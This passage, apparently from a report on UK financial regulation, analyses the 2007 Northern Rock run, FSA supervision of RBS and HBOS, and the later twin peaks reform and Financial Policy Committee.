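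### Would anyone have used the powers?

The Bank's own reports give reason to doubt that the crisis would have been much milder if it had been able to enforce its warnings. In April 2007 the Bank believed that the system was highly resilient and that no single vulnerability was likely to erode banks' capital significantly. A committee with that view would have had trouble justifying a severe restriction on lending.

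Suppose the Bank had been able to raise the minimum capital requirement in July 2006, and had raised it from 8% to 9% of risk-weighted assets. A mortgage lender would have needed £4.50 of capital for every £100 of loans instead of £4. It could have survived a slightly larger loss, but the change would have done little to stop wholesale lenders withdrawing their money a year later. A limit on wholesale funding would probably have been more useful, and in 2009 the FSA suggested considering one, but the Bank had left wholesale funding off its main list of dangers in 2006. Any measure would also have needed time to work, and by 2006 asset prices had been rising for about four years.

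Most experts elsewhere were no more worried. Growth and inflation had been unusually steady, and many economists thought that securitisation had made banks safer by spreading their risks among more investors. The International Monetary Fund made this argument in April 2006, though it also warned that credit was growing unsustainably in several countries. Central banks had come to concentrate on stable prices and paid less attention to their older role of watching over the financial system.

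Anyone who did want to act would have met strong resistance. Turner told the Commons Treasury Committee that before the crisis the FSA had been criticised for being too "heavy and intrusive", and that speakers on both sides of the Commons had favoured a lighter touch. If the FSA had tried to restrain mortgage banks in 2004, he said, many people would have accused it of denying ordinary families the chance to own a home. King imagined the banks telling such a regulator that they had made huge profits for almost ten years and employed better-qualified risk experts than the FSA did, then challenging it to prove that their risks would end badly. It could not have proved this, and the banks would have lobbied ministers in the meantime. The economist Charles Goodhart said that during a boom, lenders, borrowers and nearly all politicians want the lending to continue.

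The committee found Turner's account plausible but did not accept it as an excuse, because the FSA was independent by law and needed no politician's permission to regulate banks properly. The committee was right about the FSA's duty, but Turner's account seems a more reliable guide to how regulators behave in a boom, and it applies to the Bank too.

There is also a case that powers would have made a difference. The Bank and many of the firms it spoke to were already sceptical about the price of risk. A requirement on all the firms would have eased what Tucker called a collective-action problem, because no bank would have had to pull back alone.

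Having the power might also have changed what the Bank thought about. Setting a capital requirement twice a year would have forced it to ask whether the current one was enough, whereas in its reports it could just list its worries and call for vigilance. Hardly anyone was asking that question in the 2000s. Andrew Haldane, the Bank's executive director for financial stability, said in 2009 that the right level of bank capital was a "chronically" under-researched question that policymakers had repeatedly avoided. It is impossible to know whether the Bank would have answered it well if it had had the power.

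Spain provides the best evidence that a regulator could act during good times. In June 2000 its central bank introduced dynamic provisioning, a rule that makes banks set money aside for loan losses before they appear. Suppose a bank loses £100 million on bad loans in an average year. If it loses only £30 million in a boom year, it must put another £70 million into a reserve. If it loses £250 million in a later recession, it can take £150 million from the reserve. Spain still had a property boom much like Britain's, so although the reserves may have given banks some protection, the rule did not prevent excessive lending.

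On balance, the evidence suggests that giving the Bank powers and changing nothing else would have led to modest, late action. The lack of powers was a real obstacle, but a larger one was that the people who would have used them did not believe the danger was severe or imminent. The powers would have helped much more if someone had also had the job of challenging this common view. *The Turner Review* proposed inviting outside academics to argue against the authorities' conclusions.

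The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted to make action less dependent on courage. It favoured simple rules that would tighten automatically as credit grew, partly because such rules are harder to lobby against. Tucker doubted that anyone could write a rule that would last. Governments had tried and failed to find a fixed rule for monetary policy, and finance changes quickly. Before the crisis, for example, banks set up separate investment vehicles that depended on them for credit, and a rule covering only the loans on banks' own books would have missed these. Someone would still have to notice that the rule had stopped working and have the authority to change it.

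## Northern Rock: three authorities in a crisis

The authorities had noticed banks' dependence on wholesale funding but had not restrained it, and in the summer of 2007 it became an emergency at Northern Rock. The Newcastle bank had been a building society until 1997. *Shattered on the Rock* (Milne and Wood, 2008) shows that savers' deposits fell from 63% of its funding at the end of that year to 22% at the end of 2006, while its assets grew from £16 billion to £101 billion. The bank raised much of the rest of its funding by selling bonds backed by its mortgages, in a few large issues a year, and it planned the next one for September. The three authorities learned in mid-August that it might run out of money. A month later it suffered what the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (January 2008) called the first run on a UK bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

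### Emergency lending, deposit insurance and bank failure in 2007

When a solvent bank (one whose assets are worth more than its debts) runs short of cash, the central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending it money until it can borrow normally again. The economist Henry Thornton described this role in 1802 and warned that rescuing reckless banks would encourage more recklessness, a problem now called moral hazard. To limit it, central banks usually demand good collateral (assets they can keep if the borrower does not repay) and charge more than the normal interest rate. In the UK, the FSA judged whether the bank was solvent, the Bank of England made the loan, and the Chancellor had to authorise it.

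Deposit insurance was weak. The compensation scheme covered the first £2,000 of a saver's money in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £20,000 in a failed bank would have lost £1,800. Such "co-insurance" is meant to make savers choose their banks carefully by leaving them with something to lose.

The UK also had no special law for failing banks, so they went through the same insolvency procedure as any other company. An administrator would have frozen Northern Rock's accounts and sold its assets gradually to get good prices for its creditors. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) that savers would have been unable to reach their money for months. In *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, Mayes stresses that it is important to spare depositors such "liquidity losses", which hurt even people who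 eventually get everything back.

Savers therefore had good reason to join a run, because anyone who left their money in the bank risked losing some of it and waiting months for the rest.

### The exercise of 2004

The authorities had known about the missing law for three years. In 2004 they held one of their first joint crisis exercises, which tested what they could do if a major financial institution ran short of cash. Officials concluded that there had been little thinking about how to deal with an insolvent firm whose failure threatened the financial system, or about who would do it. In 2005 the three authorities agreed that the law effectively left them two choices, letting such a firm fail or bailing it out, and that these would not be enough in a crisis.

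Progress was slow. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the authorities decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks. In May 2007 they agreed to prepare a consultation document, and a discussion paper came out in October, a month after the run.

The National Audit Office found that the Treasury had not prioritised the work because the economy was doing well and other crisis planning seemed more pressing. The authorities' exercises also covered a cyber attack and a flu pandemic, and the Treasury's financial stability team had one senior civil servant and 16 officials. In UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), Edward Leigh, who chaired the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, said that the Treasury had done little about a weakness evident as early as 2004 and was "caught flat-footed".

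Divided responsibility explains little of this delay. The memorandum of understanding made the Treasury responsible for financial legislation, and the Treasury knew about the problem from taking part in the exercises, but it put the problem aside. It began its project in early 2007, and permanent legislation followed in February 2009, so the work took about two years even with a crisis to speed it up. If the Treasury had started in 2005, the law might have been ready in time, although Parliament might have had little interest in failing banks during a boom.

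### August: frozen markets and the search for a buyer

On 9 August 2007, after losses on American subprime mortgages, the markets for mortgage bonds and for lending between banks froze. The next day, a Friday, the FSA contacted the firms it considered most at risk. On Monday Northern Rock replied that it would be in difficulty if the freeze continued. Senior officials from the three authorities discussed the bank on Tuesday 14 August, and Mervyn King heard about it that day. Alistair Darling, who had become Chancellor that summer, heard on Wednesday. On Thursday Northern Rock's chairman, Matt Ridley, telephoned King, and they discussed possible emergency support.

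The basic news had therefore reached the key people within a week, but detailed information was harder to get. In *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, Plenderleith (2012) found that the Bank at first depended on the FSA for data about individual banks' cash positions. This data was not forward-looking and lacked the detail needed to plan an emergency loan. Plenderleith, who was mainly reviewing the Bank's loans of 2008, called this an "underlap" too.

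The authorities and Northern Rock pursued three solutions at the same time: a recovery in the markets, a sale to a stronger bank, and a loan from the Bank of England.

In August several banks asked the Bank of England to lend extra money to the whole market without charging a penalty rate. There were also calls for it to lend for longer periods and accept a wider range of collateral. The FSA passed on the banks' request but later refused to tell MPs whether it had supported it. King set out his objections in a letter on 12 September. He thought the banking system was strong enough to cope and that investors would gradually work out what the frozen assets were worth. He also thought easy loans would lead banks to expect a rescue whenever they took too much risk.

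The European Central Bank, which worried less about moral hazard, had brought forward some of its lending to early August and withdrawn the extra money later. The Treasury Committee thought the Bank of England should have been similarly active, but the committee could not say whether this would have saved Northern Rock. Milne and Wood consider it very unlikely because Northern Rock needed so much money. Wood was a specialist adviser to the committee's inquiry, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

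Northern Rock led the search for a buyer, which began on 16 August, and the FSA encouraged and monitored the talks. A large high-street bank showed serious interest for two or three days, but it wanted to borrow about £30 billion from the Bank of England for two years without a penalty rate. King, who had not taken part in the talks with the bidder, said the request reached him through the FSA as "one pretty vague telephone call". He advised Darling to refuse, and Darling did.

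Both men were reluctant to have a central bank act as a commercial lender to a healthy company. King had also received legal advice that the loan would be state aid under European competition law, and the two men concluded that the authorities would have to offer the same terms to any other bidder. King thought a public offer of £30 billion to anyone willing to take over Northern Rock would have been a disaster for the bank.

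King also argued that takeover rules prevented the authorities from arranging a quiet sale over a weekend, because shareholders needed time to consider a bid and rivals a chance to make their own. Adam Applegarth, Northern Rock's chief executive, agreed that nobody could have completed a sale in a weekend, but he believed that simply announcing an offer from a well-known bank would have reassured savers enough to prevent a run. His theory is hard to test because nobody made a firm offer.

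Meanwhile, the formal process moved slowly. Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, wrote to Darling on 29 August that Northern Rock was running into "quite substantial problems". Darling, King and McCarthy first met as the Standing Committee's principals on 3 September, 25 days after the markets froze.

### The emergency loan

By Monday 10 September, a loan from the Bank of England was the only option left. The Bank's deputy governor John Gieve first spoke to Applegarth about it that day, more than three weeks after Ridley and King had discussed the idea. On Tuesday Northern Rock's auditors warned the FSA that the bank might not be able to stay in business. The authorities decided the same day that they could not keep the loan secret.

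King told MPs on 20 September that four apparently unconnected pieces of legislation had kept the Bank from lending secretly, according to *King questioned over Northern Rock debacle*. The most direct obstacle was the EU's Market Abuse Directive, which required listed companies to disclose information that could affect their share price. They could delay disclosure only if the delay was unlikely to mislead investors and they could keep the information confidential. Lawyers advising the authorities considered the directive a barrier even if the lending could be kept secret. King also complained about the rules on takeovers, insolvency and deposit insurance, which made a quick private rescue difficult and gave savers good reason to withdraw their money once they heard of one.

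The Treasury Committee accepted that the legal advice was important but doubted that it was decisive, because so many people in the markets would have known about such a large loan that the news would probably have leaked. Later events support the committee's doubt. In October 2008, with the directive still in force, the Bank of England secretly lent to HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland. The loans peaked at £61.5 billion, and the Bank did not reveal them until November 2009. Plenderleith says secrecy was possible in 2008 because so many banks were by then using the Bank's facilities that these loans did not stand out, and because the authorities understood the legal limits better. The committee thought the authorities should have examined the options for secret lending much earlier in 2007.

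The authorities decided to make the loan public and agreed to Northern Rock's request to delay the announcement until Monday 17 September. The bank wanted the weekend to increase its website's capacity and prepare its staff. It could not wait longer because the £5 billion of mortgage bonds it had planned to issue that Monday had no buyers.

The plan lasted two days. On Thursday 13 September rumours spread in the markets, and at 4 pm senior officials decided to announce the loan at 7 am on Friday. According to the Treasury Committee, the BBC reported at 8.30 that evening that Northern Rock had asked for and received emergency support. Officials and the bank were still settling the terms in the early hours of Friday. The official announcement included the FSA's judgement that Northern Rock was solvent and had good loans, but savers had already heard that their bank needed rescuing.

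### The run and the guarantee

Queues formed outside branches on Friday morning. Northern Rock had only 72 branches, many with just a couple of counters, and money-laundering checks meant a large withdrawal could take 15 minutes, so it did not take many customers to fill the pavement. Most people withdrew their money online, by telephone or by post, but the website crashed under the demand, which alarmed them further. Between Friday and Monday savers took out £4.6 billion, a fifth of the bank's retail deposits, and its share price fell by 56%. The cost of insuring against a default by Bradford & Bingley or Alliance & Leicester, two similar lenders, also rose.

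Gieve told MPs the authorities had realised that news of the loan might frighten savers more than the money reassured them, but had thought the risk worth taking. They had also seen the markets react badly about two weeks earlier, when Barclays borrowed from the Bank of England. Gieve said it was clear by Friday that they had not done enough to reassure savers.

A government guarantee could do that, but nobody had one ready. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, had only "some vague recollection" of a working group mentioning the idea. Senior officials considered it properly only after the run had accelerated, and King and Darling said they first discussed it on Sunday 16 September. Darling decided that day to offer one. Officials could not settle its terms before the markets opened on Monday, so he announced it after 5 pm, at a press conference with the US Treasury Secretary. The government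 would guarantee all existing deposits at Northern Rock while the instability lasted.

The queues disappeared, and the pressure on other banks eased. Savers still withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of September. The Treasury extended the guarantee several times, first to wholesale lenders on 20 September. The guarantee eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities.

King argued that announcing the guarantee with the loan would have been irresponsible, because people would have asked why the guarantee was necessary. This is a reasonable argument against announcing a guarantee on Friday morning, but not against drafting one that Darling could have announced that afternoon.

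### Unclear authority, missing law and disagreement

In January 2008 the Treasury Committee found "a significant failure of the Tripartite arrangements", but advised against dismantling them. Darling had accepted that he was ultimately in charge, but the committee thought outsiders could not see a clear leadership structure. It said the authorities should have completed and announced the loan within hours of deciding on it. It also called the failure to plan for a guarantee "a serious error of judgement" by the senior officials. It found no sign of a communications strategy and believed this had contributed to the run.

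These failures had different causes, and not all of them were underlaps.

| What went wrong | Main cause | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities had no orderly way to close the bank or move its deposits | Missing law, which the Treasury had postponed | Powers gap |
| Savers had good reason to run | Partial insurance and slow repayment | Partly an ownership gap, partly a powers gap |
| The Bank of England did not offer the market easier loans in August | Disagreement over moral hazard | None |
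| No sale took place | Legal limits, reluctance to lend and the lack of a firm offer | Partly a powers gap, perhaps an information gap |
| The authorities could not lend secretly | Disclosure law and the risk of a leak | Partly a powers gap |
| The loan and its announcement were not ready | Late preparation | Ownership gap |
| The guarantee came on the fourth day of the run | No prior planning | Ownership gap |
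| Savers heard no single, clear message | No visible leader | Partly a command gap |

The Bank of England considered the request for lending in August and refused it, so the argument over lending was not an underlap. The Bank may have been wrong, but a clearer division of responsibility would not by itself have changed its decision. If Darling had disagreed with King, there might have been a command gap, since the memorandum kept the Treasury out of the Bank's operations.

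Deposit insurance is harder to classify. The FSA could change the scheme's limits through its own rules, and did so after the crisis, which suggests that the low cover was partly an ownership gap. But paying savers quickly required a new insolvency procedure, which only Parliament could provide.

There is less evidence of a command gap than the committee's criticism of the leadership might suggest. Darling had the final say over public money, and he used it to reject the £30 billion loan, authorise the emergency loan and guarantee the deposits. None of these decisions appears to have stalled because nobody could settle a disagreement between the three authorities. But the question of a guarantee reached Darling and King too late. Any of the three authorities could have started preparing for a run in August, but the memorandum did not clearly give the job to any of them. If one official had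 been responsible for planning in case the loan failed to reassure savers, the guarantee might have come on Friday or Saturday, when it could have prevented much of the run. Unclear responsibility probably delayed the authorities by two or three days during the run, and lost them some of the weeks in which they could have prepared the loan.

The missing law had a larger effect, because it left the authorities with no good alternative to a public rescue. When Bradford & Bingley failed a year later, the same three authorities, working under the same memorandum but with a temporary law passed in February 2008, moved its savers' deposits to Abbey National within two days. The National Audit Office also credits their experience with Northern Rock and their earlier monitoring of Bradford & Bingley, so the new powers do not explain all of the improvement. But without the new law, the authorities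 would not have had the power to transfer the deposits, however well they had planned.

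## How much of the failure came from divided responsibility

The authorities also did badly where one of them clearly had the job, which suggests that divided responsibility was not the main cause of the failure. The FSA alone was responsible for supervising Northern Rock, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS. It could question their managers, demand data and raise their capital requirements. All three banks still needed emergency loans from the Bank of England between September 2007 and October 2008, and official reviews criticised the FSA in all three cases.

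### Three banks with one supervisor

In March 2008, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) published the main findings of an internal audit of its supervision of Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007. The auditors found that too few people supervised the bank, their managers did not check the work properly, and nobody pressed the bank hard enough about how changing markets might affect its business. They considered the case extreme even by the FSA's own standards.

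In those 31 months, supervisors held only eight of the FSA's regular "close and continuous" meetings with the bank, none of them in 2005. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that five of the eight took place on a single day and two were telephone calls. A department that mainly supervised insurers oversaw the bank until June 2006, and the bank was not grouped with other deposit-taking banks until February 2007.

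*Risk lessons from the FSA* (The CFO, 2008) reports that about eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel decided the bank needed less attention and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three. Supervisors gave the panel no serious financial analysis because FSA procedures did not require any. The division of responsibility between regulators did not prevent the FSA from making a simple comparison with other banks, which might have shown how unusual Northern Rock's funding was.

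The FSA's board replied that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The board had an obvious interest in saying so, but the failure of RBS gives the claim some support, because the FSA had supervised that bank much as it intended to.

The government put £45.5 billion into RBS to prevent its collapse. A review team for the Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) counted 511 FSA meetings with the bank between 2005 and October 2008, compared with an average of 472 for its peers. The supervisors had largely done what the FSA expected of them, except over RBS's capital in March 2008.

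The FSA had few people supervising RBS in the years before the bank took over the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. There were seven in January 2005 and about four and a half by October 2007, when RBS completed the takeover, counting half of a team that also covered Barclays. In 2011 there were 23. The member of the shared team who covered investment banking at both RBS and Barclays left in September 2007, and a colleague with other duties filled in until April 2008.

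The supervisors noticed some of the dangers. In 2005 they considered capping RBS's commercial lending because of its large property loans, but decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's board. They asked RBS to fix 42 problems in 2005 and 16 in 2007. RBS also received a "regulatory dividend", lighter supervision as a reward for cooperation and good controls.

The FSA had no formal power to approve or reject the ABN AMRO takeover, although Adair Turner, its chairman, wrote in the foreword that a determined FSA could arguably have blocked the deal by other means. RBS based its bid mostly on public information and financed much of it with short-term debt. When the FSA's board discussed the rival bids from RBS and Barclays, it talked about how to share responsibilities with the Dutch central bank but not about the risks of the deal.

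The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, reviewed the third bank in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). The review shows that the FSA had identified several of the main risks years before the bank failed, including its commercial property loans and its reliance on wholesale funding. But the supervision team changed manager three times, and in late 2005 senior staff took items off the list of problems HBOS had to fix so supervisors could concentrate on what seemed most important. The FSA avoided criticising the bank's business model because it did not want to look like a "shadow director". Reports to the FSA's board before the crisis raised no concerns about HBOS's soundness.

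The possible underlap at HBOS was between regulators in different countries. The FSA relied heavily on foreign regulators to oversee the bank's overseas businesses, and its supervisors seem to have been unsure how much of HBOS's lending to companies the Australian regulator was checking.

The Independent's *HBOS collapse was the result of a catalogue of FSA failures* quotes the review's conclusion that a more sceptical and interventionist approach "could have delivered different outcomes". This goes further than the FSA's board went over Northern Rock, and the bodies that reached this conclusion had less reason to defend the FSA.

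The Bank of England's *HBOS Report Press Conference* (2015) partly defends the supervisors on the grounds that light-touch regulation and weak international standards had left them without the tools they needed. This defence is more convincing for capital than for liquidity. The capital rules came from international agreements and were very weak. The FSA later estimated that RBS's capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% under the definition in Basel III, the post-crisis accord. Under Basel III, a bank like RBS should hold at least 9.5% in normal times. But there were no international or European numerical standards for liquidity, so the FSA was free to set its own. Its senior managers had consciously given liquidity a low priority, and all three banks ran short of cash.

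### The dispute over structure

Parliament's first major inquiry put most of the blame on Northern Rock and its supervisor, the FSA. In January 2008 the Treasury Committee called the bank's directors the "principal authors" of its difficulties and said the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The committee wanted to keep the tripartite system but give one authority the powers to deal with failing banks. It proposed a new deputy governor at the Bank of England for this role rather than the FSA, because it thought regulation needed some "creative tension".

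The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee gave more weight to structure in June 2009. It criticised the unclear division of roles between the three authorities and wanted the Bank to have formal responsibility for macroprudential supervision. The new government went further in July 2010 and proposed breaking up the FSA.

The government's case was that there was an underlap between the Bank and the FSA over system-wide risk, and that the FSA's remit was too wide, running from the largest investment banks to the smallest financial advisers. The second problem is also structural, but it comes from giving one body too many jobs rather than from an underlap, so more coordination between regulators would not cure it.

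There is good evidence that the FSA neglected banks' soundness in favour of its other work. The RBS review team went through the FSA board's papers from January 2006 to July 2007. One of the 61 major topics concerned the soundness of banks, as did one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports and five of the 229 items from the managing director responsible for the big retail banks, making seven out of 400 in total. Much of the agenda concerned the treatment of customers, after a series of scandals over the selling of pensions and mortgages. A programme called Treating Customers Fairly also took up a lot of supervisors' time.

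The breadth of the remit may not fully explain this. Non-executive directors of the FSA told the review team they had understood that sound banks mattered but had thought the banks were safe. The FSA had earlier overhauled its supervision of insurers after serious trouble at Equitable Life, which also shows that a regulator with both jobs could pay attention to soundness when it saw a problem.

Turner took this side in a 2009 interview with Prospect, saying, "The institutional architecture is the least important issue here." As chairman of a body that the Conservatives planned to abolish, he had an interest in saying so. But John Gieve, a former deputy governor of the Bank, did not favour the plan either, even though the Bank stood to gain from it. He thought the authorities could correct the defects without such a large change, and feared that putting all the responsibilities in one place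 would encourage groupthink.

Turner accepted that there had been a gap between the Bank's and the FSA's responsibilities, but he thought they could have closed it by working together more intelligently. By 2011 he put more weight on how regulation was structured. In his foreword to the RBS review, he argued that a regulator responsible only for soundness would stay focused on it even when most of the world believed the risks were low.

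### Other countries' structures

In the interview, Turner supported his view by comparing Spain, where the central bank supervised banks, with Canada, where a separate body did. People thought both countries had come through the crisis well. Australia and the Netherlands are another useful test because they already had "twin peaks" regulation, with one regulator for the soundness of firms and another for their conduct.

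| Country | Supervisor of banks' soundness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A separate body outside the central bank | No large bank failed |
| Spain | The central bank | Banks looked fairly strong in 2009, but many savings banks later needed rescuing |
| Australia | A separate prudential regulator, under twin peaks | No large bank failed |
| Netherlands | The central bank, under twin peaks | The state nationalised the Dutch parts of Fortis and ABN AMRO in 2008 and put capital into ING |
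| UK | The FSA, which also regulated conduct | The state took over or recapitalised several large banks |

Spain's reputation did not last. Its savings banks had lent heavily on property, and in 2012 the state took over Bankia, a large bank formed from several of them. The government borrowed about €41 billion from a euro-area rescue fund to repair the banks. Central bank supervision had not prevented a property boom from ruining lenders.

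The Dutch case is evidence against the view that twin peaks would have protected the UK. The Dutch prudential supervisor was also the central bank, much like the arrangement the UK later adopted, and the largest Dutch banks still needed public money. Australia did better with twin peaks, but it also benefited from Chinese demand for its minerals and a government guarantee of bank funding. Its prudential regulator had also missed warning signs at HIH, a large insurer that collapsed in 2001.

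Canada's rules may have mattered more than the location of its supervisor. Canada generally limited banks' assets to about 20 times their capital. The UK had no such limit, and HBOS ended 2007 with assets 30 times its shareholders' equity, though the two ratios define capital differently.

The Bank of England's record also gives little reason to think that it would have supervised better than the FSA. Before 1998 it supervised BCCI, which regulators closed in 1991 because of massive fraud, and Barings, which collapsed in 1995 because of losses that one trader had hidden.

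Five countries are too few to measure the effect of regulatory structure, but they do show that twin peaks was neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent large bank failures.

### Statistical evidence

Studies of many countries can, in principle, separate the effect of supervisory structure from other differences between countries. Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, examined whether supervision affected how well economies withstood the crisis. Their data covered 102 countries, according to Todesco in *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*. They measured how far each country had merged its supervisors, how involved its central bank was in supervision, and how independent and accountable its supervisors were.

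Countries with more unified supervision proved less resilient, which seems to count against the FSA model. But countries with more independent and accountable supervisors were also less resilient, and central bank involvement made no significant difference. Accountable supervisors are unlikely to have made the crisis worse. More likely, the countries with the most modern supervision also tended to have large, open financial sectors that were badly exposed in 2008. The study included a measure of financial liberalisation, but this may not have captured the whole difference. An economy's resilience also depends on much besides its banks, such as trade and government spending.

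Quintyn and his co-authors recommended separate agencies for macroprudential and microprudential supervision, so that each could check the other. The UK had formally divided the work in roughly this way since 1997. Their recommendation therefore depends on whether the macroprudential agency has real powers, and their measure of central bank involvement may not have captured this.

Eichengreen and Dincer (2011), in *Who Should Supervise?*, reached a more favourable view of agencies like the FSA. They classified the main bank supervisor in up to 140 countries from 1998 to 2010 as the central bank, an independent agency or an agency that depended on the government. A simple comparison could mislead because governments choose their own structures, so one of their methods matched countries that had independent agencies with similar countries that did not. In these comparisons, bad loans were lower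 in the countries with independent agencies, by 1.5% to 2.4% of GDP.

The results for banking crises were weaker. Over the whole period, no type of supervisor was significantly linked to crises. When Eichengreen and Dincer left out the years after 2006, countries with independent agencies had somewhat fewer crises, but the result depended on the period and the method. Leaving out those years excludes the financial crisis that began in 2007, which matters most here. The finding on bad loans has a similar weakness, since few loans look bad at the peak of a boom.

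A European Central Bank working paper, *The architecture of supervision* (2019), explains why combining monetary policy and supervision could help, mainly by improving the flow of information. SUERF's *Central banks as bank supervisors* reports that the paper found no link between combining them and greater instability, though the result varied with the method.

These studies test whether it matters who supervises banks, but not whether some risks are left with no supervisor. Eichengreen and Dincer, for instance, recorded only the main supervisor where several bodies shared responsibility. Their data therefore list the UK as having an independent supervisor and don't show the gap between the FSA and the Bank. The studies give reason to doubt that moving supervision into the central bank makes banks much safer, but they provide little evidence about underlap.

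### What a better division could have changed

If the UK had adopted twin peaks in 1997 but officials had held the same beliefs about banks, a separate prudential regulator would probably have put more people on RBS and HBOS, and might have compared Northern Rock with other banks. But it would have applied the same international capital rules and probably shared the common view that financial innovation had made banks safer. The politics would have been the same too. In May 2005 Gordon Brown promised regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That June, Callum McCarthy, then the FSA's chairman, wrote to Tony Blair, the prime minister, to reassure him that the FSA was not heavy-handed, pointing out that only six people supervised HSBC. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

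If instead the tripartite system had stayed in place but its leaders had thought a long freeze in wholesale funding was a serious possibility, the FSA could have written liquidity standards and demanded more capital from the fastest-growing banks. The Bank's warnings would have had a more receptive audience, and the Treasury would have had a reason to speed up the law on failing banks. The banks would have objected, and ministers might have sided with them, so a good result would not have been guaranteed. Still, that recognition of the risk would probably have done much more than a reorganisation.

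Shared mistaken beliefs therefore look like the largest of the three causes, although no study has measured their share. They explain why regulators in many countries let banks hold so little capital, and why the FSA paid so little attention to liquidity. Poor supervision made the failure worse, most clearly at Northern Rock, where the FSA fell short of its own low standards. Better supervision there might have restrained one reckless bank, but it would not have stopped the wider crisis.

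Gaps between the authorities' responsibilities caused a smaller part of the failure. They left the Bank's analysis of the whole system unconnected to the FSA's powers. Because of these gaps, the authorities also lost preparation time and probably two or three days during the run on Northern Rock. Most of the weak supervision of individual banks happened inside the FSA, which was responsible for supervising them and could have done it better.

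These causes are not fully independent, because how a government divides work affects which beliefs officials have to examine. The FSA's board could spend a year and a half on other business without deciding whether banks were safe, because there was always something more urgent to discuss. A board responsible only for the soundness of firms would have had to consider whether banks were safe, though in 2006 it might well have concluded that they were.

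## What the twin peaks reform changed

The UK reformed its system in two stages. In 2009 the Labour government kept the three authorities and gave them new duties. The coalition that took office in 2010 abolished the FSA and divided its work between two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) for the soundness of firms and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for their conduct. It also created a Financial Policy Committee (FPC) in the Bank of England to deal with risks to the whole system. The new structure took effect on 1 April 2013.

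### The repair of 2009

The first reform, the *Banking Act 2009*, gave the Bank of England a duty towards financial stability but no tools to restrain a boom. It required the Bank to aim to work with the Treasury and the Financial Services Authority (FSA).

In July 2009, HM Treasury's *Reforming financial markets* defended the 1997 division of responsibilities. It argued that no model of regulation had fully protected any country, and that Canada, Germany and Japan had since adopted similar models. The Treasury proposed to give the FSA a stability objective too. The Bank would add possible actions to its published warnings and discuss which authority should take them. A Council for Financial Stability would replace the Standing Committee. It would have the same three members, with the Chancellor as chair, but it would also have a basis in law, published terms of reference and quarterly minutes.

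Published minutes would have made it harder for the FSA to ignore a warning. But the Bank and the FSA would have kept their existing responsibilities, and the Council would have had no power to overrule either. MPs asked how the Bank could carry out its new duty using only words. Paul Myners, a Treasury minister, replied that the Governor would do so "by participating fully in the process". The House of Commons Treasury Committee called the new Council "largely cosmetic". Although the plan relied on cooperation, the committee also learned that Mervyn King had "no idea", two weeks before the Treasury's paper was published, what it would contain.

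The committee did not want a larger reorganisation yet. Its chairman, John McFall, said in the UK Parliament's *Report on banking regulation and supervision* (2009) that institutional reform should wait until the macroprudential tools had been designed.

The Council was never created. It was central to the debate when MPs examined the bill, according to the House of Commons Library's *Financial Services Bill* (2010). The law firm Proskauer's *The New UK Financial Services Act 2010* reports that the government dropped it to save the rest of the bill during the "wash-up", the hurried bargaining over unfinished bills before an election.

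### Taylor's proposal

The new government turned to the twin peaks model, which the UK had rejected before. Michael Taylor, an academic who had worked at the Bank of England, set it out in a 1995 paper called *Twin Peaks*. Taylor later recalled that until then few academics or policymakers had thought the structure of regulation made much practical difference.

Taylor (1997) argued in *Redrawing the regulatory map* that the old boundaries between banking, securities and insurance no longer matched the market. Gordon Brown made the same observation in 1997 and concluded that the UK should merge its regulators. Taylor wanted to divide them by purpose instead, with one commission for financial stability and another for consumer protection. The first would check the soundness of banks, insurers and fund managers and vet their senior managers, according to Treanor (1996) in *Regulators back Taylor's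 twin-peaks theory*. The second would make sure firms treated retail customers fairly, and would prosecute insider dealing. The heads of two of the industry's own regulators supported the idea.

The reform separated the two jobs partly because they need different skills. A prudential supervisor studies a bank's loans and funding to judge what could go wrong over the next few years, and often works in confidence because publicity could start a run. A conduct regulator examines sales methods and complaints, and may want publicity so that customers know they can claim. The UK government wrote in 2010 that the two kinds of work require "different approaches and cultures" and are difficult to combine.

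The aims can also conflict. Suppose a bank has sold unsuitable insurance to a million customers and owes each £500, but has only £400 million of capital above its legal minimum. The conduct side wants the bank to repay the £500 million at once, while the prudential side wants it to pay over several years. Inside a single regulator, managers settle this privately, and the more urgent or visible aim may win. Two regulators have to argue their cases to each other, and somebody needs the authority to decide if they can't agree.

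### The Financial Policy Committee

The *Financial Services Act 2012* works mainly by amending older laws. Section 2 changes the Bank of England's objective from "contribute to protecting and enhancing" stability to "protect and enhance" it. Section 4 creates the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) by inserting new sections, starting at 9B, into the Bank of England Act 1998.

Section 9C makes the FPC responsible for identifying, monitoring and acting against systemic risks. These include unsustainable credit growth, which neither the Bank nor the FSA had considered its job to restrain. The FPC must also support the government's economic policy, as long as this is compatible with stability. Its stability duty does not authorise action that the committee itself thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth in the medium or long term, a limit that banks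 would probably cite in a boom.

The 2010 plan had given Bank executives six of the eleven voting seats. Under the Act they have five of ten: the Governor, three deputy governors and the executive who leads the analysis of threats to stability. The other five are the chief executive of the FCA and four people the Chancellor appoints. A Treasury representative attends but does not vote.

The committee can make recommendations to anyone. It can require the PRA and the FCA either to follow a recommendation or to explain why they have not (section 9Q). It can also give these two regulators directions, which they must carry out as soon as reasonably practicable (sections 9H and 9I). A direction can apply to a class of firms but not to one specific firm. It cannot set the method or the deadline, or require a regulator to exceed its legal powers.

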